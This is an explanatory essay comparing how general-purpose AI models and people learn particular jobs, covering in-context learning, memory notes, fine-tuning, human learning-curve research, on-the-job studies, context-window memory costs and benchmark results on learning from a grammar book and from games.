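# How general-purpose AI models learn particular jobs and narrow skills, compared with people

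## The claim, and the three places where a model can keep what it learns

Developers train general-purpose AI models on very broad data, mostly text, and people use them for many kinds of work. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. They hold more facts than any one person and beat most people on many written tests. Some researchers argue that the models still learn a particular job or a rare skill less well than a person who does the work for a few months. Others think that the gap is closing or matters little.

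A new bookkeeper at a small firm can keep a ledger in her first month, but she does not yet know that the main supplier sends every invoice twice, or that the owner pays for fuel for the firm's van and her own car with the same card. She asks questions, and people correct her mistakes. By the sixth month she has mostly stopped asking, and she catches mistakes that nobody told her to look for. Part of what she has learned is tacit knowledge, which people use at work but have not written down and often cannot state.

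A general-purpose model given the same job starts well ahead of the bookkeeper. It can recite the rules on depreciation and quickly sort a thousand card payments. But at the start of the sixth month it knows no more about the job than it did on the first day, unless somebody has arranged for it to be given the owner's explanations again.

The reason lies in how these models work. A model is a large network of units, and numbers called weights set how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, as the AI news site Transformer explained in *Teaching AI to learn* in January 2026, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful output. Much of this training is predicting text. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, perhaps over thousands of steps, a grader scores the result, and the training procedure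 adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After release, the weights normally stay fixed.

From then on the model works from its weights and its context window, which is the limited amount of text or other input it can take in at once. Transformer puts the window of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, at roughly 2 million tokens (pieces of words), or about 25 novels. The software around the model, called a harness, selects what goes into the window, gives the model tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet, and runs it in a loop until the task is done.

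### Three places to keep a lesson

A lesson from the owner can therefore end up in the current session, in stored text or in the weights.

The session is the easiest place for a model to keep what it learns. The owner types that fuel for the van is a business cost and fuel for the car is not, and the model applies the rule to the next two hundred payments. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that the model improves by using what is in its context window while its weights stay the same. A model can learn quite subtle things this way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described drafting essays with a model passage by passage. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but once he had rewritten a paragraph himself and shown it the result, its suggestions for the next one were good. The model lost that grasp of his style when the session ended.

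Stored text outlasts the session. The harness, or a person, saves a note, a summary or a skill file (a text that sets out how to do a recurring task) and puts it back into the window next time. Transformer explains that when Claude appears to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database, much as it would consult an attachment. A note that the supplier sends every invoice twice would probably be enough for the bookkeeping model. But the model loses whatever the note leaves out. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard for, because the summary of the session did not include the reason for it. He compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing written instructions to the next. He allows that summaries suit software engineering better, since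 so much of that work is already text. Bookkeeping suits them better than the saxophone does, but less well than software engineering.

The weights are the most durable place to keep a lesson and the hardest to change. A developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, perhaps the firm's past ledgers with the corrections marked. The lesson then takes up no room in the context window. But somebody has to collect the data and run the training, and the model may lose earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Praise or complaints in a chat don't by themselves change the weights.

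Transformer reserves the word "learning" for changes to the weights. An employer has little reason to be so strict, because if the model books the next fuel payment correctly, it hardly matters where the rule was stored. The broader usage also fits continual learning, which means improving from experience after deployment while keeping earlier abilities. Continual learning does not have to be fast, though people sometimes read that into the term. A system could keep learning for years and still need a thousand examples for something the bookkeeper learns from one.

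### Being good at something and getting better at it

Most of this argument rests on the distinction between skill and intelligence that François Chollet drew in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill is how well a system does a task. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what was built into it beforehand (its priors), how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks lie from that experience. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a given task, so its skill at that task is weak evidence of how well it would handle a different one.

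Chollet's example is chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it very well must have learned it, probably with abilities that would also help them learn other things. Most hiring relies on a similar inference, that a candidate who has mastered one firm's accounts will likely master another's. He argues that this reasoning holds only for people, so a chess program's skill doesn't show that it could learn anything else.

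A system whose skill comes from extensive training data or built-in knowledge may file invoices as well as any other. Chollet writes that performance on a task is the right measure when people only want the system to handle the task as first specified. But few jobs stay as first specified. A bookkeeper, for example, has to adjust when the firm changes banks or opens a second shop.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 payments a month need judgement specific to the firm. The bookkeeper gets 55 of them right in her first month and 5 more each month after that. The model gets 71 right in its first month and, with the help of notes, 1 more each month after that.

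| Month | Bookkeeper, correct out of 100 | Model, correct out of 100 | Bookkeeper, total so far | Model, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 71 | 55 | 71 |
| 3 | 65 | 73 | 180 | 216 |
| 5 | 75 | 75 | 325 | 365 |
| 6 | 80 | 76 | 405 | 441 |
| 9 | 95 | 79 | 675 | 675 |

The model starts 16 ahead and the bookkeeper gains 4 on it each month, so she draws level in month five and is ahead in month six. A firm that chose between them by a test in the first month would have picked the model, which was the wrong choice for the long run. But their totals do not meet until month nine, so a firm that needed help for only half a year would have done better with the model. Assuming steady improvement also favors the bookkeeper, since people's progress usually slows. If hers had stopped at 74, she would never have caught up.

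A new release can raise a model's score even though nobody has taught it anything about the firm. Suppose that in month six the developer releases a successor that gets 85 right on its first day. The model is ahead again because its starting level has risen, but its rate of improvement is the same. A chart of scores over time wouldn't show which of the two had changed.

Months are also a crude unit because they don't show how much experience the learner had. Sample efficiency is the amount of skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, measured here per payment. The bookkeeper gained 5 points from each 100 payments. A model that rehearsed on ten million simulated payments over the same month might gain the same 5 points and would be far less sample-efficient, though a firm that paid nothing for the rehearsal might not care.

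### Where the dispute began

Patel's essay came out on 2 June 2025, and much of the later debate is a response to it. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast. The tools were meant to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, which are short tasks with text as both input and output, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. It bothered him more that they stayed at five. He wrote that a model might start above the average person, but he had no way to give it general feedback that would make it better. His human editors had become very good, mostly by noticing small things for themselves and thinking hard about what his audience liked. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He would take an even bet on 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes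 from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, and on 2032 for one that learns any white-collar job as readily as a person does. For example, after six months as a video editor, the second AI would understand the channel and its audience.

This is one person's experience with the models of early 2025, on tasks where quality is a matter of taste, but it carries some weight because Patel badly wanted the tools to work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the difference between people and models was one of degree. He suggested that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is similar to reinforcement learning. He said models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but were improving at both. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would already solve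 Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy product. He added that in software engineering, models usually failed for other reasons, such as confusion, before on-the-job learning became the limit.

On 25 November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. He described a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one and then, when told about the second, brings back the first. He also compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and another who does nearly as well after 100. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he said models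 are an even more extreme version of the first.

Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from much less data than models do. He infers that people have a better way of learning, though he declined to say what he thinks it is. This is an expert's argument, with no measurement to support it.

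Sutskever's complaint also differs from Patel's. A bookkeeping model that kept every correction permanently would resolve Patel's worry about losing lessons. But if the owner then bought a motorbike and the model charged its fuel to the firm because the correction had mentioned only a car, Sutskever's worry about generalization would remain.

The third source, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), proposes defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits human ability into ten parts, following a standard theory from psychology, and gives each part a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. In one task, a tester teaches the model a procedure for cleaning a certain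 type of data set and asks for it again after a week's worth of other experience. Another example, which could be one of the bookkeeper's own tasks, is to format the balance sheet to the new standard discussed that week.

If a notes file counts as a tool, the zero follows from the design of the test. The rules require a new session with external tools off, and a model with fixed weights and an empty context window has nowhere to keep the procedure. Hendrycks and colleagues would defend this design, because they regard long contexts and document search as workarounds that hide a missing ability. They call the underlying condition "amnesia". But the bookkeeper may use a notebook at work without being marked down for it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the comparability of memory, tools and prompting among the questions that the test's long record with human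 subjects cannot settle.

The zero's effect on the total depends on how the scores are averaged. In a plain average, it lowers a model's total by at most ten points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages in which strength in one ability cannot make up for the absence of another. GPT-5's working-memory results, for example, have an ordinary average of 43.8 but a geometric mean of 1.9, because one of the four parts is zero. Neither total predicts how well a model would do in a job. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly leave specialised, economically valuable know-how out of their definition of AGI.

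This argument began over models that their makers have since replaced. By June 2026, Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* set out an optimists' case in which models solved more ambitious problems over longer stretches and learned visibly better within a session. The optimists would handle the bookkeeper's case by fitting her six months into the context window. The other side still disagrees. A March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, reported in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, argued that AI systems stop learning once in use and depend on engineers to retrain them when conditions change.

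### Three different claims

"Models learn worse than people" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

One claim concerns adapting to a particular job. The learner has to take in hundreds of small facts and preferences, few of them difficult, remember them for months, and drop the ones that go out of date. Patel returned to this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he argued that people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to the company and even to the day. The evidence is mostly users' reports and tests on paid work. A test that scores a first attempt measures only the model's starting level, so even a high score may have no bearing on this claim.

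A deep niche skill is one narrow ability, at a high level, for which few examples exist. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was textbook image classification and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel objected to the amount of training involved, since every laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training run, and then another for the next small task. Both can be right. Useful evidence on this claim would be the number of labelled slides a model needs to reach the biologist's accuracy, compared with the number she needed.

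Solving one hard problem, such as proving a theorem, requires much less memory, because one success is enough and the solver doesn't need to retain anything afterwards. If a computer can check the answer, a model can make thousands of attempts and keep only the one that works, which no mathematician has time to do. Models look strongest on this kind of problem, and Sutskever's first student would do well on it too. But a proof found this way is little evidence of whether the same model would remember, in month six, which card the owner uses for the van.

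## How people become good at a particular job

The bookkeeper in the invented table gained the same five points every month. Real learners improve fastest at the start. Someone who reconciles supplier statements will save minutes between the first statement and the tenth, and only seconds between the hundredth and the hundred-and-tenth. Psychologists draw this as a learning curve, and the usual formula for it is

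T(n) = a + b·n^(−c)

where T(n) is the time that the nth repetition of a task takes. The floor, a, is the time the task would still take after unlimited practice. On the first attempt the learner needs b on top of that, and c sets how quickly this extra time shrinks.

Suppose the bookkeeper reconciles one statement every working day, and that a is 4 minutes, b is 16 minutes and c is 0.5. Her first statement takes 20 minutes. Multiplying b by n to the power of −0.5 means dividing it by the square root of n, so by the fourth statement the extra 16 minutes have fallen to 8, and the job takes 12 minutes. The extra time halves again each time her total number of statements quadruples.

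In a 1981 review, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that this formula, a power law, described practice at almost anything people had timed, including rolling cigars and reading inverted text. The main alternative is an exponential curve, in which each repetition removes the same share of the remaining extra time. The table compares the two curves for the bookkeeper, with both set to match at the first and sixteenth statements.

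| Statement | Time in the job | Minutes, power law | Minutes, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first day | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | first week | 12 | 16.1 |
| 16 | three weeks | 8 | 8 |
| 64 | three months | 6 | 4.0 |
| 256 | one year | 5 | 4.0 |

If her times follow an exponential curve, she has practically reached her best time after three months, whereas if they follow a power law, she is still two minutes slower than her eventual best and will keep improving slowly for years.

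Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort replied in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000) that the power law came from averaging. They fitted power and exponential curves to thousands of individual learning records, and the exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set. Averaging can make learning appear to slow down even when each person's rate is constant. If two clerks start with the same extra time, and one halves hers every 2 repetitions and the other every 20, their average extra time halves after about 5 repetitions, again after 15 more, and again after another 20.

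In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues accept that diagnosis but add that some learners' records plainly do not fit either curve, because both assume that gains shrink steadily from the first attempt. In a clear majority of the kinds of experiment they examined, the evidence favoured a delayed exponential curve, in which fast improvement begins only after a slow start.

Each of these curves covers a single task, but a job consists of many tasks, some done far more often than others. After a year the bookkeeper has reconciled about 250 statements but prepared only four quarterly tax returns. If the time per return falls at the same rate as in the power law above, the fourth return still takes 60% as long as the first. Some of the difference between a bookkeeper with six months' experience and one with five years' is probably just that the second has done the rare tasks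 more times.

### Patterns and single facts

The best-known evidence of what changes in learners, besides their speed, comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players and found that masters considered better moves, but not more of them. Masters could also look at a position for five seconds and put nearly all the pieces back from memory.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. On the first try the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

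Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembered groups of pieces, which they called chunks, since he did not simply have a better memory. Short-term memory holds only about five items, but if each item is a familiar cluster of four or five pieces, a player can remember twenty or more. Chase and Simon found signs of the chunks in how quickly players placed the pieces. When a player copied a position he could see, he usually placed the pieces from a single glance less than two seconds apart. When he rebuilt a position from memory, he placed pieces in the same short bursts, with longer pauses between them.

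The study tested only three players, and its result for random boards needed correction. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 1996 meta-analysis by Fernand Gobet and Simon, in which experts kept a slight but reliable advantage even on random boards, apparently because a few familiar clusters turn up by chance. That fits the idea of chunks fairly well. Simon and Chase also estimated that a master's store of chess knowledge is about as large as an adult's vocabulary and takes about as long to acquire, roughly ten years.

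An experienced bookkeeper probably reads a ledger in a similar way, seeing a duplicate invoice where a novice sees two lines with similar amounts. She developed that skill over years, but she learned from a single remark that the main supplier sends everything twice. A theory of learning has to explain how the same brain does both, and how it can store a new fact at once without damaging what it learned slowly.

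McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores single episodes quickly and keeps them separate. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes its connections only slightly with each experience, and so picks up what many experiences have in common. In their theory, the hippocampus then replays recent episodes, partly during sleep, and the neocortex gradually absorbs them along with other experiences. This would explain why people with damage to the hippocampus have trouble forming new memories of events but often keep older ones.

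Simulations showed why a single learning system would struggle. Researchers trained a small artificial network on facts about plants, birds and fish, then taught it about penguins, which are birds but swim and don't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly, but its answers about other animals got worse, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. When they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, it learned more slowly and kept nearly everything it had learned before. The theory that the brain has a fast and a slow learning system rests on such simulations and on evidence from brain damage and recordings of animal brain activity. It is therefore more than an analogy, though it doesn't predict how many repetitions a bookkeeper needs to learn a task. A general-purpose model has a fast store in its context window and a slow one in its weights, but in ordinary use it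 doesn't replay what is in the context window to train the weights.

### Practice, ability and the plateau

People do not necessarily get better at a job by doing it for longer. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) collects cases in which people had stopped improving at a level far below what they could do. Experienced Morse operators stayed at one speed for long periods, then got dramatically faster when a promotion depended on it. Typesetters with around ten years in the trade raised their output by 58% to 97% over twenty weeks when they were offered a bonus for it. Clerks who added figures every day worked much more slowly than they could when they tried.

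Ericsson and colleagues concluded that people become experts through deliberate practice, meaning effortful activity designed to improve performance, and that repetition alone is not enough. A violinist is practising deliberately when she works on the four bars she always gets wrong while a teacher corrects her, but not when she plays through a favourite piece for enjoyment. According to Hambrick's (2013) summary of the 1993 research, elite musicians had accumulated thousands more hours of deliberate practice than less accomplished players. Ericsson and colleagues went much further, arguing that inborn talent has little direct effect on how good an adult finally becomes.

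Later work has weakened that claim. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald found that differences in deliberate practice were associated with roughly a quarter of the differences in people's performance in games, about a fifth in music and sport, and 1% or less in the professions. Macnamara and Maitra then tried to replicate the 1993 violin study. According to Inside the Arts' *Revisiting Deliberate Practice* (2019), practice explained 26% of the differences between their violinists, compared with 48% in the original study.

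A share of variance describes differences between people, so the low figure for the professions doesn't mean that professionals learn nothing by practising. If every bookkeeper in a firm had practised for exactly 500 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if they had learned everything they knew that way. Few professions keep records of practice, and many of the available studies measured something closer to experience. Ericsson objected that the meta-analysis counted activities he didn't consider deliberate practice. His complaint about the category is fair, but excluding those activities leaves very little evidence from ordinary jobs for his own claim.

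Some managers who hire generalists say that in their experience a bright and conscientious newcomer reaches a professional level in months, and someone with four years in an industry performs about as well as someone with twenty. Research on hiring gives them some support. Ericsson and colleagues cite a 1984 analysis by Hunter and Hunter, in which cognitive ability had an average correlation of 0.5 with early job performance. That correlation accounts for a quarter of the variance in performance, far more than the meta-analysis attributed to practice in the professions. The 0.5 was statistically corrected for unreliable measurements and for the narrow range of people who get hired. An older review of more than a hundred studies, without such corrections, found an average correlation of 0.19, or about 4% of the variance.

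Both numbers are higher than 1%. But the same article cites a review in which ability tests predicted performance less and less well as workers gained experience, so the advantage of high scorers seems to be largest when they start the job. The typesetters had reached a plateau, as the managers would expect, but it was far below their limit.

If people do most of their learning in the first year or so, a model that is to replace a typical worker only has to match someone with about a year of experience, rather than twenty. That is a much lower target, though the bookkeeper also improves most during that first year. And if Chollet is right about the chess program, an employer can't interpret a model's test scores the way Hunter and Hunter interpret a candidate's.

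### What a worker can't take to the next employer

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but usually cannot say how. Much skill at work is similar. A good support agent senses when a customer has misdescribed a fault, but she may be unable to write down the rule she is using.

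Tacit knowledge is not always specific to an employer. A chess master's patterns are largely tacit, but he can use them in any game. Knowing that a supplier sends every invoice twice is useful only inside the firm, but it can be written down in one line. The hardest knowledge to replace is both tacit and specific to an employer, such as knowing how a particular colleague works, or what a programmer learns about a project over several years.

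*The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) examines how much of a person's skill is specific to one workplace by studying heart surgeons, many of whom operate at several hospitals in the same few months. A surgeon has the same dexterity and training at each hospital, but works with different nurses, anaesthetists and equipment. Workers who change employers are harder to compare in this way, because they also get older and more experienced in the meantime.

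The study covered every coronary bypass operation in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital. The study estimated each patient's chance of dying in hospital based on the patient's condition, the recent records of the surgeon and the hospital, and the number of bypass operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, counted separately for that hospital and for all others.

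Surgeons had better results when they had more practice at the same hospital. When the number of operations a surgeon had done there was one standard deviation higher, the predicted death rate was 0.34 percentage points lower, a reduction of nearly a fifth from the average of 1.8%. An equally large increase in operations elsewhere went with a fall of only 0.01 points, a difference indistinguishable from zero. If experience carried over fully between hospitals, the two increases would have had the same effect. Huckman and Pisano calculated that moving each surgeon's patients to that surgeon's main hospital would affect about 1,400 patients a year and prevent roughly 12 deaths out of 598.

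The study doesn't prove that the surgeons were learning, because nobody assigned them to hospitals at random. A busy surgeon may have enough influence to get the best anaesthetist. When Huckman and Pisano added the surgeon's share of the hospital's operations as a measure of influence, practice at the same hospital was still linked to better results. But the contrast with practice elsewhere became weaker, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight. The researchers also could not tell whether surgeon and team had learned to work together or had suited each other from the first day. The study does show fairly clearly that the performance of even very highly trained people depends partly on where they work.

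### A support agent's first months

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) tracks how people improved at an ordinary job over time, with and without help from an AI model. It covers 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses for a large software company. A typical chat lasted 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong.

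New agents resolved about 1.8 problems an hour. Those who never had the assistant reached about 2.5 over the next eight to ten months. Their managers coached them weekly, but often had time only to point out a weak number and tell them to work faster. Agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 after two months and more than 3 after five. Agents who got it in their fifth month improved at the ordinary rate until then and faster afterwards.

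| Agents | At the start | After two months | After five months | After eight to ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 1.8 an hour | | | about 2.5 an hour |
| Had it from the start | 1.8 an hour | 2.5 an hour | more than 3 an hour | |

The assistant monitored the chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. Its maker built it by fine-tuning GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on a large set of the agents' conversations, labelled with how long each took and whether it solved the problem. The maker gave extra weight to chats by top performers, who tended, for example, to ask more questions before offering a solution. The model learned such habits from the text without anyone having to write them as rules. Models can therefore learn at least some tacit knowledge from written records.

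The curves are a rough comparison, since the agents who got the assistant were already somewhat better than the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared each agent with her own earlier record and found an average gain of 15%. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%, while the most skilled hardly gained at all and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. That is what one would expect if the assistant was mainly passing on what the best agents already did. Results elsewhere may differ. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found signs that an assistant improved customers' experience more than it helped solve their problems.

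When the assistant broke down, the researchers could see whether agents had learned anything from it. During these outages, agents who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than before they had it, while agents who had used it for only one month were barely faster. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning showed this improvement. Outages were rare and the estimates are noisy, but the results suggest that agents were learning the job through the assistant as well as relying on it.

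There is much less evidence that the assistant itself got better at the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked that the system was not getting worse, and found that agents who joined later, with a more recently updated version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier agents had. They also worry about what the assistant will learn from in future, because the top agents followed more and more of its suggestions and so contributed fewer solutions of their own. Its knowledge of the job came from chats in which people had already worked out what to say. It helped most with moderately rare problems, which individual agents seldom met but which came up often enough in the firm's records for it to learn from. When it had too few examples of a problem, it offered no suggestion and the agent had to work out the answer.

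## Learning within a single session

A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, eighty in a fairly large model. Each layer computes three shorter lists from it, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, then blends their values, giving most weight to the closest matches. This step, called attention, is the only place where one part of the text can affect how the model treats another. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

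Suppose the owner has typed that fuel for the van is a business cost, and two hundred lines later the model reaches a payment marked "van, diesel". The queries from that line match keys from the owner's sentence, so the values from that sentence enter the calculation and make the model likely to write "business cost" next. The weights determine what counts as a match, and they do not change in the process.

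In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described one small part of this machinery, called an induction head. One attention unit marks each token with the token that came before it. A unit in a later layer then finds earlier appearances of the current token and copies whatever came next. If the word "stationery" followed a supplier's name on page one, the model will be more likely to predict "stationery" when the name appears again. These units form during training, without anyone programming them, because text repeats itself and a model that can use earlier text predicts it better. The researchers had strong evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in very small models, but only indirect evidence for large ones.

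A token's keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. This cache holds everything the model has picked up in the session. The software deletes it when the session ends or shortly afterwards, and the next session starts with an empty cache and the same weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that people have no such hard boundary, since connections in the brain change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime.

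### Could six months fit in the window?

Patel's optimists would let the model keep its whole first half-year on the job in the context window. How much memory that takes depends on the size of the cache:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Each layer has several attention units, or heads, working in parallel, and the head size is the length of each key or value. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model whose design Meta published in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and it normally uses 2 bytes per number. One token therefore takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte, while its text takes about four bytes on a disk. The cache would be eight times as large if each of the model's 64 query heads had its own keys and values.

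Any count of the tokens in six months of office work is a guess. Suppose the bookkeeper reads for two hours a day at 240 words a minute, spends an hour in conversation at 150 words a minute, and writes 2,000 words. That makes about 40,000 words, or 53,000 tokens, a day, and 6.6 million tokens over 125 working days. If the model is also given screenshots of her screen, one every ten seconds for six hours a day at 1,000 tokens each, they add another 270 million tokens.

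| What is in the window | Tokens | Cache, with Llama 3.1 70B's design |
|---|---|---|
| One page of text | 700 | 0.2 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B's full window | 128,000 | 42 GB |
| A typical leading model's window in late 2026 | 1 million | 328 GB |
| Six months of the bookkeeper's words | 6.6 million | 2.2 TB |
| The same with screenshots | 277 million | 91 TB |

The third row uses the window sizes in IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking of models by users' blind votes. All ten leading general models there have windows of about 1 million tokens, half of what Google offered with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A window that size would hold 19 working days of the bookkeeper's words, or less than half a day of her screen.

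So for words alone the claim is off by a factor of about seven, a gap that a few years of engineering could plausibly close. Developers can store the cached numbers less precisely or let layers share them, and the leading models, whose designs are mostly unpublished, may already need much less memory than the table suggests. For a job that runs through a screen, the factor is closer to three hundred. Each customer also needs a separate cache, whereas all users can share Llama's weights, which take up about 140 GB. Beyond roughly 430,000 tokens, the cache for a single job is larger than the weights.

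A model may also use text poorly even when all of it fits. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models twenty documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. GPT-3.5 answered about 76% of the questions correctly when that document came first and about 54% when it was in the middle, slightly worse than with no documents. Later models find single facts in long texts much more reliably. But the bookkeeping model would also have to detect that something the owner said in week nine cancels something she said in week two.

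Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that accuracy may fall when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. Patel infers that skill learned on short tasks does not fully carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into the remark. If Amodei is right, the obvious remedy is to train on longer texts. The six-month case would require continuous records of several million tokens in which the early parts still matter at the end, and few such records exist.

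Patel also objects that a cache that only grows is unlike human learning. People compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them generalize. He compares the model to the rare people who can recall tables of random numbers years later. The optimists answer that it doesn't matter how wastefully a model learns in training, because the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They care about how quickly it learns within a session, which several experiments have measured directly.

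### Learning a language from one book

The best-known early test used Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar of more than 500 pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shared with a correct version. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

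Models in 2023 could fit only parts of a Kalamang grammar book in their context windows at a time. In 2024 Google put the whole book into Gemini 1.5's context window and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same book. The comparison rested on a single human learner, but many people took it as proof that a model could learn a skill by reading a textbook.

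Seth Aycock and colleagues then tested the book's grammar explanations and its translated example sentences separately, and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. An ordinary translation model, fine-tuned on the sentence pairs, did about as well as a language model given the whole book. The language models did learn from the book, but mostly by matching patterns in the examples. If the same held for bookkeeping, the owner would do better to attach fifty correctly booked payments than to write a manual. Current models may learn more from explanations than those of 2024 did.

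### Twenty games with hidden rules

Most workers learn by trial and error as well as from written material. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested trial-and-error learning in *Learn2Play Bench*, using twenty text games they wrote themselves. The player gets a goal and a list of possible actions but has to discover the rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, hard work does nothing for the player's career, while stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. A model cannot have read about such a rule in training, so if it later plays by the rule, it almost certainly learned it from the game.

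Players attempt each game several times, and each attempt is called an episode. Fifteen games have five episodes. Five harder games have ten episodes and each count three times as much, so the two groups have equal weight in the total score. A score of 100 represents the best known result in a game, which Li and colleagues calculated exactly for most games and estimated for others. Every model played every game in three separate trials, with no memory carried over between trials.

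Four numbers summarize the results. Max is the highest score in a trial, and Mean is the average over all its episodes. Learning gain is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few (two at each end in the short games, three in the long ones). Learning slope is the steepness of the line that best fits the scores, in points per episode. A player who scored 20, 30, 50, 60 and 60 in five episodes of a short game would have a Max of 60, a Mean of 44, a learning gain of 35 and a learning slope of 11.

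Li and colleagues ran eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents that gives a model a command line and files. They then tried two of the models in their developers' own harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also paid college students to play, between 21 and 30 for each game, with a bonus for the highest scores. The students used the same game interface, without code or AI tools.

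| Player | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 5.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
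| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
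| All students, average | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

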